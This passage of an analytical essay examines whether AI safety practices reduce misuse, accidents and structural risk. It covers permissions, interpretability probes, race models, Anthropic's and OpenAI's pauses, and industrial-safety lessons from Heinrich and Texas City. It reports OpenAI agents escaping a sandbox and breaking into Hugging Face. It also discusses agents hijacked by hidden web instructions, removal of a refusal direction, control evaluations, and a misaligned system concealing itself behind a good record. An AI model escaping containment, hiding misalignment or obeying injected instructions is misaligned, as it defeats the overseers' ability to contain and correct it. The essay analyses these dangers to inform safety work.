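Limiting what the system can access follows the security principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its job requires. An AI agent often has a narrower job than a human employee, so a developer can apply the principle more strictly. Shah and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could read the internet but write only to a short list of approved sites, a restriction that would prevent many human programmers from doing their jobs.

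Limiting an agent's permissions carries over better than vetting because it works whatever the cause of a bad action. The agent may be misaligned, it may have misunderstood, or an outsider may have hijacked it by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, but in each case it can do only what its permissions allow.

Permissions protect least when a malicious person sets them. A criminal who runs an agent on his own computer will give it whatever access it requests. Permissions also don't help when the danger is the information itself, since a user who wants instructions for making a poison only needs the model to answer.

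The evidence for both forms of access control is still thin. Shah and colleagues call the field emerging and rely mostly on examples from banking and biology. Least privilege is a sound principle, supported by decades of work in computer security. But AI agents are more useful when they have more access, so users will be tempted to widen the permissions, and the limits may not hold in practice.

### Interpretability

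Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Like monitoring, it addresses the failure to notice a problem, but it could reveal the problem before the model has done anything wrong.

To reduce misuse, developers can train a small detector, called a probe, to recognise the internal activity that accompanies harmful requests. The model already produces this activity when processing a request, so the probe needs very little extra computation. To address misalignment, researchers hope to find out whether a model that behaves well in tests has a hidden aim, or whether the explanation it gives for an answer is the real one.

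The "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o is some of the better evidence that one intervention on a model's internals could reduce both misuse and accidents. Weakening the feature should help whether the bad training data came from a saboteur or a careless contractor. But the researchers knew their models were misaligned because they had made them that way. It is harder to find an unknown problem in a model that looks normal, or to show that the model has no such problem.

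Shah and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that interpretability was too undeveloped to check for hidden misalignment or test whether explanations are faithful. A probe shows only that some pattern of activity tends to accompany harmful requests, and that pattern may not be what drives the model's behaviour. This may be enough for a filter that uses little compute and has other checks behind it, but it is not enough to certify that a model is safe.

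A better understanding of a model can also help an attacker. Shah and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that removing a single direction in a model's internal activity could make it comply with harmful requests. An attacker needs access to the model's internals to do this, so the value of interpretability against misuse depends partly on information security.

It also helps little when the problem lies outside the model. The agent that causes a blackout because it does not know about overdue maintenance will show no internal sign of danger, so the operator would do better to improve the maintenance records.

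### Shared topics are not shared protection

If some practices reduce both misuse and accidents, we might expect researchers from different traditions to work on them together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines how much this happens between AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics has mostly dealt with injustice and other present harms, while AI safety has concentrated on technical failures and the risks of more capable systems.

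The researchers collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. Of these, 1,775 were ethics papers from that field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the team gathered 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They then listed the risks and remedies that each field discusses, and one team member labelled every paper from its title and abstract.

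The fields overlap in seven areas of risk: systems that nobody can explain, badly specified systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, opaque training data, performance that drops in new conditions, and malicious use. Their remedies overlap in five areas, since both fields study human values and preferences, resistance to attack and misuse, the mathematics of AI systems, how people interact with these systems, and how to explain what the systems do.

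Few of the papers try to connect the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engages with the other field's positions and one for how far it combines the two fields' ideas. They counted a 3 or 4 as high, and left out 19 papers whose full text they could not obtain.

| Type of paper | Engages with the other field | Combines the fields' ideas | Papers |
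|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Coexisting | Low | High | 72 |
| Bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Confrontational | High | Low | 32 |

Despite the 95.4% figure, a quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers mention the other field, usually in passing. A low score isn't necessarily a fault, since a paper about a narrow problem in robot control may have no reason to discuss fairness.

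None of the 59 bridging papers is labelled as covering robustness and adversarial resilience, the work of making systems behave properly when they meet unusual or hostile inputs. About a fifth of the disengaged papers are, and the same rate would give around twelve of the 59. Bridging papers concentrate on values, such as whose preferences a model should follow. Robustness is an obvious candidate for a practice that reduces both misuse and accidents, because hostile inputs may come from an attacker and unusual ones may arise by chance. The labels are based on titles and abstracts, with at most three per scheme, so some of the 59 may still discuss robustness in their text.

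The language model GPT-6 Luna scored every paper, and the researchers checked 272 of its decisions, including all 172 papers it had first placed outside the disengaged group. Their initial agreement with the model was modest, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons justified, so the higher figures do not measure independent agreement.

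The other 100 papers they checked were a random sample of those the model had called disengaged. Even if the model had been right about all 100, it could plausibly have been wrong about 3% of the whole group. That would be about 100 papers, which is a lot compared with the 163 in the other three groups. The conclusion that most papers are disengaged would still hold, but the finding about robustness might not, because it depends on which few papers count as bridging.

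A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, sorted the arguments in those 163 papers into themes. Nobody compared its results, or the hand labelling of risks and remedies, with an independent coder's, but the themes are still a useful guide to what authors worry about. Roughly three-quarters of the papers from each field question what tests of AI systems can establish. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a warning from Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) that a probe meant to detect whether a statement is true may instead be detecting whether it contains a "not". Among papers that bridge the fields, 13 of 38 safety papers discuss public oversight, compared with 1 of 21 ethics papers.

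None of this shows that a practice protects against both misuse and accidents. The division between ethics and safety differs from the one between misuse and accidents, since researchers in both fields study malicious use and unintended harm. Researchers who study the same topic may also need different methods. In interpretability, for example, ethics researchers may want an explanation that helps a rejected loan applicant challenge the decision, while safety researchers may want to know which internal mechanism produced it. A method could do one of these well and be useless for the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves call for systematic studies of how the two fields' safeguards interact, because some interfere with each other.

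To test a practice directly, a developer would try the same safeguard against both dangers. DeepMind's plan already includes the two tests this would require. In misuse testing, a team plays a hostile customer and tries to get harmful help from the model. In what Shah and colleagues call a control evaluation, the team prompts or fine-tunes the model to attempt harm itself and sees how far it gets. If a developer ran both tests against one monitor and published both detection rates, outsiders could see how much of the monitor's protection against one danger carries over to the other. Covering mistakes would require a third test, in which an honest user gives a well-behaved model a task with a crucial fact missing.

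## Whether safety practice can reduce structural risk

Most practices that reduce misuse and accidents are things a developer does to its own AI systems. The main objection to relying on them for structural risk too is that, on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, this risk would often stay about the same even if one developer were careful. Shah and colleagues left structural risk out of their technical plan for much the same reason.

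One company's precautions could leave the overall risk of disaster unchanged if its customers move to competitors. Suppose, hypothetically, that five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster this year. The chance of at least one disaster is then 9.6%. If one company becomes perfectly safe and nothing else changes, that falls to 7.8%. But suppose its precautions slow it down and its customers move to the other four companies, which grow and now run a 2.5% risk each. The chance of at least one disaster is then 9.6% again.

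The size of this effect depends on how many customers switch suppliers. Competition sometimes rewards safety, as when people pay more for a car that protects them in a crash. That incentive is much weaker when the harm falls on people other than the buyer. A firm choosing an AI supplier has little reason to pay extra for a slightly lower chance of a pandemic, because almost all the benefit would go to other people.

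### How competition can cancel a safety gain

Making a technology safer can encourage people to use it more, or to use riskier versions of it. If a safeguard halves the risk of each deployment and companies respond by deploying three times as often, total risk rises by half.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, study this effect with a mathematical model of two states racing to use a powerful new technology. The winner loses nothing. The loser suffers a loss between 0 and 1, called enmity because it measures how much each state would hate to see the other win. A disaster gives both states a loss of 1, so even bitter rivals would rather lose the race than suffer one. Each state tries to minimize its expected loss.

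In each round, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology it knows how to build. There are three levels of knowledge, and each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level at the end of a round. At the top level, the technology is safe and always works. Below that, the most powerful version a state can build gives it the best chance of winning but the highest chance of causing a disaster. A state at the second level can instead choose a cautious version, which is weaker but better understood. If both states deploy, the one with the more powerful version gets the first chance to win or cause a disaster.

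Suppose two states are both at the second level, with settings from Stafford and colleagues' charts. The cautious version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a 45% chance of winning, and otherwise nothing happens. If both states use it, the race has an 8.7% chance of ending in disaster. With an enmity of 0.3, each state's expected loss is about 0.22, with 0.09 from disaster and 0.14 from the chance that the other side wins (the parts are rounded). A state that switches to the powerful version will almost certainly end the race at once, so its expected loss is only slightly more than that version's chance of causing a disaster. The state gains by switching if that chance is below about 21%.

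The table applies the same reasoning to other cases. It assumes that the states settle on the safest pair of choices in which neither would gain if it alone changed its choice.

| Chance that the powerful version causes a disaster when a state uses it | Chance that the race ends in disaster, enmity 0.3 | Chance that the race ends in disaster, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 25% | 8.7% | 26% |
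| 20% | 21% | 21% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 8% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

When enmity is 0.3, research that cuts the powerful version's risk from 25% to 20% raises the total risk from 8.7% to 21%, because both states stop using the cautious version. Further cuts lower the total, but it stays above 8.7% until the powerful version's risk falls to about 8%. When enmity is 0.6, the states already use the powerful version when its risk is 25%, so the same research lowers the total from 26% to 21%.

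Making a technology safer raises total risk when rivals have been avoiding its most dangerous version and the improvement is large enough to persuade them to use that version but too small to offset the added danger. Stafford and colleagues prove a result like this for evenly matched states, provided the cautious version carries little risk and works moderately often. Their numerical calculations suggest that it also holds when one state is ahead.

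They also find that a state that has fallen behind can be more dangerous than one that is level with its rival. If enmity is moderate or the weaker state's technology is poor, that state waits, and catching up would raise the shared risk. If enmity is high and its technology has a decent chance of winning, it gambles on a version it barely understands. Catching up would then lower the shared risk, because the state could get the same performance more safely.

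Stafford and colleagues did not test this theory on real arms races, and they assume that each state knows how advanced the other is. The results hold under several changes to the assumptions, including adding a third state and letting a disaster harm mainly the state that caused it. Their closest real example is that major military powers have held back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A partial improvement in reliability might persuade governments that these weapons are safe enough even though substantial risks remain. AI companies may behave differently from states because a court can make a company pay for harm and a regulator can shut it down.

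### How safety practice could still help

One reply to the objection is that a practice can start in one company and become a rule for all of them. If a rule halved the risk from each of the five companies in the earlier example, the chance of a disaster would fall from 9.6% to 4.9%, and no company would lose customers to a careless rival. A rule can also prevent safety research from backfiring. If both states in the race had to use the cautious version, research that made the powerful version safer would not lead them to switch to it.

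Zwetsloot and Dafoe say such a rule requires a shared view of the problem, agreement on where to set the limit, technical means to check compliance, and political means to punish violators. Within a country, they think the biggest obstacle is usually that regulators lack money and expertise. Meeting these requirements is harder between countries, but they give two examples of rivals doing so at least for a while: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

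Another reply is that safety research can make caution less of a competitive disadvantage. In the race with an enmity of 0.3 and a powerful version that carries a 20% risk, both states use the powerful version. Suppose researchers raise the cautious version's chance of winning from 45% to 65% without making it riskier. Both states can then settle on the cautious version, which lowers the total risk from 21% to about 7%. This suggests that the effect of safety research depends on which technology it improves.

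Even this can backfire between friendlier states. If enmity is only 0.15, two evenly matched states do best to wait until one of them has mastered the technology, which carries no risk of disaster. Each state then has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is 0.075. Trying the original cautious version once would raise that loss to 0.0875, but trying the improved version would lower it to 0.0725. Both states would therefore stop waiting, and the total risk would rise from zero to about 7%. In the race model, lowering enmity is the only change that never increases risk, and safety research by itself does not make rivals less hostile.

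Verification could help a state or company that would hold back if it knew its rivals were doing the same. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leading state shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement if each side expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. When the rewards of winning are high, this works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small.

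Inspectors would have to be careful about what they reveal. Stafford and colleagues warn that greater openness could make a state that was too weak to compete strong enough to take risks. Evidence that a rival's safeguards work could ease a race, but revealing how to build the rival's system could intensify it.

### What AI companies have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risk, is a good test of the one-actor objection because Anthropic has come to accept much of it. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out capability levels and the protections needed at each to keep risk acceptable. If the protections were not ready, Anthropic would pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly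 requires us to temporarily pause training" if AI progress outpaced safety.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The old pledge was less firm than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

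Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, describes a "collective action problem" in which one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections. Those others would then set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

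The race model partly supports this argument. If a leader's pause lets a rival catch up, the shared risk may rise, as Anthropic fears. But if the rival is hostile and was already willing to take risks, catching up may make it more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in concluding that it should keep going, which is a reason to want stronger evidence than its own judgement.

Some of the promises in the policy now depend on what competitors do. These promises concern "highly capable" AI models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

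| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it can |
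| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation that worries people about a race. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it clarified in April that the policy leaves it free to do so (Anthropic, 2026).

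The company used that freedom in November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of its next model's early training by six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the pause.

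OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

These pauses show that a leading company can slow down without waiting for a law or for every rival to join in. They may also cost less than companies fear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delay, although many things affect a share price, and one rise is weak evidence of whether the delay lost it customers over the following year. Whether the pauses made a disaster anywhere in the industry less likely depends on what other developers did in the meantime, and nobody has measured that.

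*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good safety practices attract talented staff and competitors copy them to keep up. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. This is one executive's account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that recruits can see and care about. It gives less reason to expect companies to copy expensive precautions that outsiders cannot check.

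In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI to set the example, which pushes others to race too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, concedes that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can still influence others from behind, though less strongly. If he is right on both points, the safety Anthropic gains by leading has to be weighed against how much its lead speeds up the field, and neither he nor Mowshowitz has an estimate of either.

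### Embedded evaluators and compulsory audits

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access who could check whether a company follows its safety rules. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and by late November it had begun working with evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which several leading companies agreed to police themselves, recommends similar steps across the industry.

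Embedded evaluators could make conditional promises more useful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of the situations in its policy applies. If every leading company had trusted evaluators who could report on its safeguards and share some findings outside the company, Anthropic would have better evidence about its rivals, and OpenAI would no longer have to guess whether others follow comparable standards. Evaluators at one company can't provide this evidence about another, and evaluators in a voluntary arrangement would have no power to halt dangerous work.

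Amodei now argues that only law can secure wide compliance. His November outline for American federal legislation has five parts: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control of the pace of development. UA.News reports that, under the auditing proposal, government agencies or licensed independent organisations would check models for dangers such as biological and cyber threats and loss of control. A regulator could block the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

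Compulsory audits would address the one-actor objection more directly than Anthropic's policy does, because they would also apply to careless competitors. Anthropic could not rewrite a law as it rewrote its own policy in February. A shared rule would also make caution less of a competitive disadvantage. For example, Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. A company that waits alone may fall two weeks behind with each new model, but if all companies wait, none loses ground to the others.

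As of the end of November, the federal audit requirement was only a proposal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised a fuller policy on the pace of development by January 15, 2027. OpenAI has also called for shared standards that would stop cautious companies from falling behind. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each new level of capability. The two companies therefore agree that common rules are needed, but agreeing on the tests and thresholds will be harder.

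An American law would still leave developers in other countries free to race. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on AI technology exports. These aims may conflict. In the race model, holding a rival back reduces risk if the rival gives up, but may increase it if the rival remains strong enough to gamble. Stafford and colleagues caution against basing policy only on the size of the gap between rivals, and suggest that building trust or discouraging both sides from deploying the technology may work better.

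### Harms that safe systems can still cause

Shared safety rules address racing because they reduce what a company or state can gain by neglecting safety. They do much less about structural harms that occur when AI works well.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe give job loss as an example, since AI may make machines cheaper for employers than workers. More reliable software gives an employer more reason to replace a bookkeeper, so an audit that improves reliability does nothing to save the job. Slower development would give workers and governments more time to adjust, but helping people who lose their income would still require policies such as retraining or changes to taxes and benefits.

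If AI systems improve with scale, large companies can keep pulling ahead and the market can become more concentrated, even when every product is safe. Anthropic recommends sparing small developers unnecessary compliance work. This could keep safety rules from adding to the concentration, but it would not remove the advantages of size, which are a matter for competition law. Gradual disempowerment could also happen even if every system obeyed its owner.

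Safety practice can reduce some nuclear risks. Stafford and colleagues describe an AI adviser that misreads intelligence, concludes that an attack is coming and recommends striking first. Better testing could make that mistake less likely. But if AI lets one state find another's nuclear submarines, the danger comes from accurate results, and more testing of the tracking system would not ease the exposed state's fear. That would require agreements between the states about what they build and where they use it, which audits of commercial AI models would not provide.

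## Whether preventing small failures prevents existential ones

A company that tests its AI systems and fixes the faults it finds should have fewer deleted databases and fewer blackouts. It is less obvious that the same work lowers the chance of human extinction, and nobody can check directly, because no existential catastrophe has happened. People who work in industrial safety have argued since the 1930s about a smaller version of this question, whether a factory that prevents cuts and bruises also prevents deaths.

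### Heinrich's 330 accidents

The argument began with H. W. Heinrich, whose book *Industrial Accident Prevention* went through four editions between 1931 and 1959. Heinrich estimated that out of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Safety trainers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich also claimed that harmless accidents and major injuries mostly have identical causes, which is now known as the common-cause hypothesis. (It has nothing to do with common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards.)

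If the hypothesis is right, a factory can learn how to prevent rare deaths by studying its many small accidents, and halving the small accidents should roughly halve the deaths. Some people believed that cutting minor injuries almost to zero would end deaths altogether. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* quotes Taubitz, a former global safety director at General Motors, who encountered this belief in the late 1980s. He and his colleagues had noticed that the hazards killing workers were unrelated to workers' sprains and strains, but senior managers were hard to persuade because they believed in the triangle.

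Nobody can now check the evidence behind the ratio. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) explains that even the people who prepared a fifth edition of Heinrich's book had only the earlier editions to work from. Heinrich also kept changing the claim without giving a reason. In 1931, he wrote that all 330 accidents had "the same cause". He called them similar in the second edition, added in the third that they involved the same person, and mentioned a study of more than 5,000 cases in the fourth. By his own ratio, over 4,500 of those cases would have been accidents that hurt nobody, and companies rarely kept files on such accidents.

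Many readers also misunderstood the top of the triangle. Heinrich counted an injury as major if anyone reported it to an insurer or a state compensation official, and most of these injuries were not deaths or even fractures. We can therefore learn very little about deaths from the ratio, and nothing about disasters. Manuele gives the example of a builder who steps backwards through an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. If Heinrich's ratio applied, the builder would have a ten in eleven chance of being unhurt.

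### Later evidence for and against

*Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) notes that the triangle's shape appears in the accident statistics of the European Union and most countries. But small accidents would outnumber deaths even if the two had entirely different causes, so the shape is no evidence for the hypothesis.

Trends over time are a better test, since harms with the same causes should fall together. Manuele cites American insurance figures in which claims by injured workers became 54.7% less frequent between 1991 and 2008. But between 1999 and 2003, claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000.

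EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* makes a similar comparison for American workplaces. Recordable injuries fell from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, yet the 5,190 deaths in 2016 were the most in eight years. This evidence is weaker because it compares a rate with a count, which can rise because more people are working. Employers may also find it easier to leave a sprain out of the records than a death.

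*Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents* describes site investigations of 99 serious accidents, 20 of them fatal. The fatal accidents differed from the others in both type and contributing factors. However, the sample was small and included no minor accidents to compare with the fatal ones.

The largest study here is more favourable to Heinrich. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether a mine with more incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. The table gives the change in the odds of a death for each additional incident.

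| Incident | On its own | Allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.6 times the odds | 1.37 times the odds |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 10% higher | No clear effect |
| Injury needing treatment but no lost days | 19% higher | No clear effect |
| Reportable event that injured nobody | 8% higher | 2% higher |

Yorio and Moore found that every kind of mine incident predicted deaths before they adjusted for hours worked and the other kinds of incident. Much of this correlation probably came from size, since bigger mines have more incidents and more deaths. After the adjustment, ordinary injuries no longer clearly predicted deaths, but events that injured nobody but still had to be reported, such as gas ignitions, roof falls and floods, did. This fits the idea that dangerous near misses predict deaths better than ordinary injuries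 do, although the estimated effects (about 1% for ordinary injuries and 2% for near misses) are too close to prove it.

Even if small failures predict large ones, that does not show that they share a cause. A badly managed mine could have both slippery floors and weak roofs, and fixing the floors would not strengthen the roofs. Replacing the managers might fix both, so whether the two problems share a cause depends partly on how far back one looks.

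Dunlop, in *Beyond the safety triangle*, describes the safety researcher Andrew Hale's middle position. Hale rejects the idea that minor and major accidents have the same causes, but recommends working out how a major accident could happen and concentrating on the incidents that could lead to one. Manuele allows something similar where a lot of energy is involved, as with heavy vehicles or electricity. This narrower version of Heinrich's idea, that a small failure can warn of a large one if both involve the same hazard, has the best support.

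### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the CSB, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, operators were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Shortly before the explosions, the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control system showed about 8 feet.

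The tower overflowed, and relief valves sent the liquid to a drum whose stack opened straight into the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The people who died were contractors working in and around temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum.

Texas City had a very low personal injury rate. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever". Yet a business plan dated two days earlier had warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. BP executives had considered intervening further but held back because the injury rate had improved. The CSB also found that the federal workplace safety regulator had concentrated on sites with high injury rates and paid less attention to rare catastrophes.

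BP also set up an outside panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), often called the Baker Panel, examined safety at all five of the company's American refineries and left the cause of the explosion to the CSB. It distinguished personal safety, which covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which covers leaks, fires and explosions. BP had improved personal safety and wrongly taken the falling injury rate as a sign that process safety was acceptable.

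The small failures that gave warning at Texas City involved the equipment and how it was run, rather than minor injuries. The CSB counted eight earlier incidents involving the same drum and stack. BP had investigated only two as safety incidents, and three appeared in none of its databases. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, liquid had risen above the level gauge's range. Acting on those events might well have prevented the explosion, but reducing minor injuries further would not have.

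### Which AI incidents give warning

An AI incident is most useful as a warning when it defeats a protection that people would also rely on in a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents defeated one when they escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. A far more capable system trying to escape human control would also have to get out of its sandbox and avoid being stopped. The incident therefore gave developers a chance to find weak barriers and practise responding while the damage was still limited, though there had been earlier signs, as at Texas City.

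Preventing voice-cloning scams is worthwhile because it protects people, but a company that prevents them well has learned little about whether it could contain a misaligned system.

Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 failures a year, of which 990 could never spread beyond the people first affected and 10 could spread around the world. These figures are invented. A practice that prevents 90% of the contained failures only reduces the total to 109. A company could report this as an 89% reduction, although all 10 of the most dangerous failures remain. If the practice also prevents 90% of the failures that could spread, only 1 of those remains, but the reported reduction rises only to 90%.

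Figures on everyday failures could mislead AI companies even more than they misled BP. Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among the main remedies for AI mistakes, but better capabilities also let a model do more damage if somebody misuses it or if it is misaligned. The same improvement could therefore make everyday mistakes rarer and the worst possible outcome more likely.

The gauge at Texas City gave a false reading because it was faulty, but a misaligned system might deliberately build up a good record to conceal its misalignment. Compliance with standards also gives limited reassurance, since Ziosi and colleagues find that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose systems and address narrow systems.

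### When developers can wait and see

The "observe and mitigate" approach, in which developers fix problems as they appear, suits most harms because early failures do little damage. If an AI assistant gives customers the wrong opening hours, for example, the developer learns from a real failure instead of guessing what might fail.

For severe harm, where even the first case may be intolerable, Shah and colleagues want developers to prepare protections before they have clear evidence that a system can cause it. They call this an "evidence dilemma" because the developer must either spend money and restrict a product based on a forecast, or wait for better evidence that may come only after a disaster.

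Small failures still matter under this approach, but developers produce many of them deliberately by attacking their own safeguards and testing for dangerous capabilities. Shah and colleagues recommend giving the staff who attack the safeguards extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, because a real adversary may try much harder than they do.

These tests are useful only if future systems resemble current ones. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that general capabilities will not jump suddenly without a comparable jump in computing power or research effort. If this assumption holds, developers can find a faulty assumption on a weaker model before it matters on a stronger one. Developers may still have little time to act on what they find, because AI systems that do research could make progress much faster in calendar time.

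Unlike observation, precaution can waste effort on dangers that never arrive and miss those that nobody imagined. Shah and colleagues themselves leave the most speculative risks for later research. Watching systems in ordinary use sometimes reveals problems that nobody anticipated, so a careful developer has reason to use both precaution and observation. For severe harms, however, it would be a mistake to treat a lack of incidents as a reason to wait.

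### What has to happen after the first failure

The explosion at Texas City damaged houses three-quarters of a mile away, and the authorities told 43,000 people to stay indoors. It was a disaster, but it could not spread from one refinery to every other. An AI failure might spread much further, because many institutions can depend on the same model. Even so, several more things have to go wrong before the outcome is existential. Sienicki and Sienicki set out an illustrative sequence:

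- An AI system, or people using one, starts something dangerous that has serious effects in the real world.
- The effects spread widely.
- Attempts to stop them fail, and the result is a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole.
- People cannot preserve or rebuild what a worthwhile human future would need.

Each step needs its own evidence. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence for the first step, but it does not show that such an attack could disable most of the world's infrastructure, let alone that humanity could never recover. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so an argument that humanity would go extinct has to explain why people everywhere would fail to adapt.

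Intervening at the later steps can also protect people when the first cause is unknown. A water company that can run its pumps by hand can keep supplying a city whether a spy, a misaligned agent or a faulty update has disabled its computers. Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure quickly, so that attackers who obtain a dangerous capability can do less with it.

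Suppose that 6 of the 10 invented failures that could spread are accidents and 4 are misuse. Each has a 10% chance of spreading worldwide. If one does, there is a 10% chance that nobody can stop it, and then a 10% chance that humanity never recovers. The risk of an existential outcome is about 1% a year (10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Preventing half the accidents lowers it to 0.7%. Halving the chance that humanity never recovers lowers it to 0.5%, because that halves the risk from both accidents and misuse.

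Recovery is less dependable than this arithmetic suggests. Extinction leaves nobody to recover, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that a loss can become permanent during a catastrophe, before rebuilding begins. They also warn that prevention and recovery may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. If an attack disables the agency meant to stop it, and that agency also holds the plans for rebuilding, both protections fail. Unlike a faulty update, a hostile actor could also target backups.

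If people lose control gradually, there may be no disaster after which to rebuild, and stores of food and spare generators would not help. Recovery would instead require a realistic way to take decisions back, such as the power to overrule an AI system and enough skilled people to do its work.

### The case that everyday harms are the danger

In Kasirzadeh's accumulative view, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes permanent collapse. If this view is correct, preventing scams, surveillance and insecure software is part of preventing an existential catastrophe.

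The accumulative view does not depend on the common-cause hypothesis, so proof that small and large AI failures have different origins would not refute it. A wave of fake recordings and a later cyberattack may have entirely separate causes, but if people have learned from the recordings to ignore official warnings, the attack will be harder to stop.

Someone who worries mainly about a sudden takeover can accept all this and still doubt that it matters much, because a sufficiently capable hostile system might defeat a healthy society as easily as a weakened one. On this view, eliminating scams could leave the main danger almost unchanged. The disagreement is largely about whether everyday harms build up faster than people repair them, and whether the resulting weakness would decide the outcome of a major shock.

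The first of these can be studied. Researchers could compare how quickly hospitals, banks or local governments recover from cyberattacks of similar size, year after year. The accumulative view would gain support if recovery slowed where AI-related harms had accumulated, then improved after people reduced those harms. It would lose support if recovery times stayed level or improved while the harms continued. Researchers would have to allow for the possibility that weak institutions cause both the harms and the slow recovery, by letting scams flourish and responding badly to attacks.

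A study like the one of American mines could test whether minor and serious AI incidents share causes. Researchers would need records of both kinds of incident at many companies, and a measure of how much each company uses AI, in place of hours worked. They could then see whether companies with more minor incidents are more likely to have serious ones later, and which kinds of minor incident predict serious ones. If only escapes, ignored alarms and other failed barriers did, a fall in the total number of everyday errors would be poor evidence of safety from the worst outcomes.

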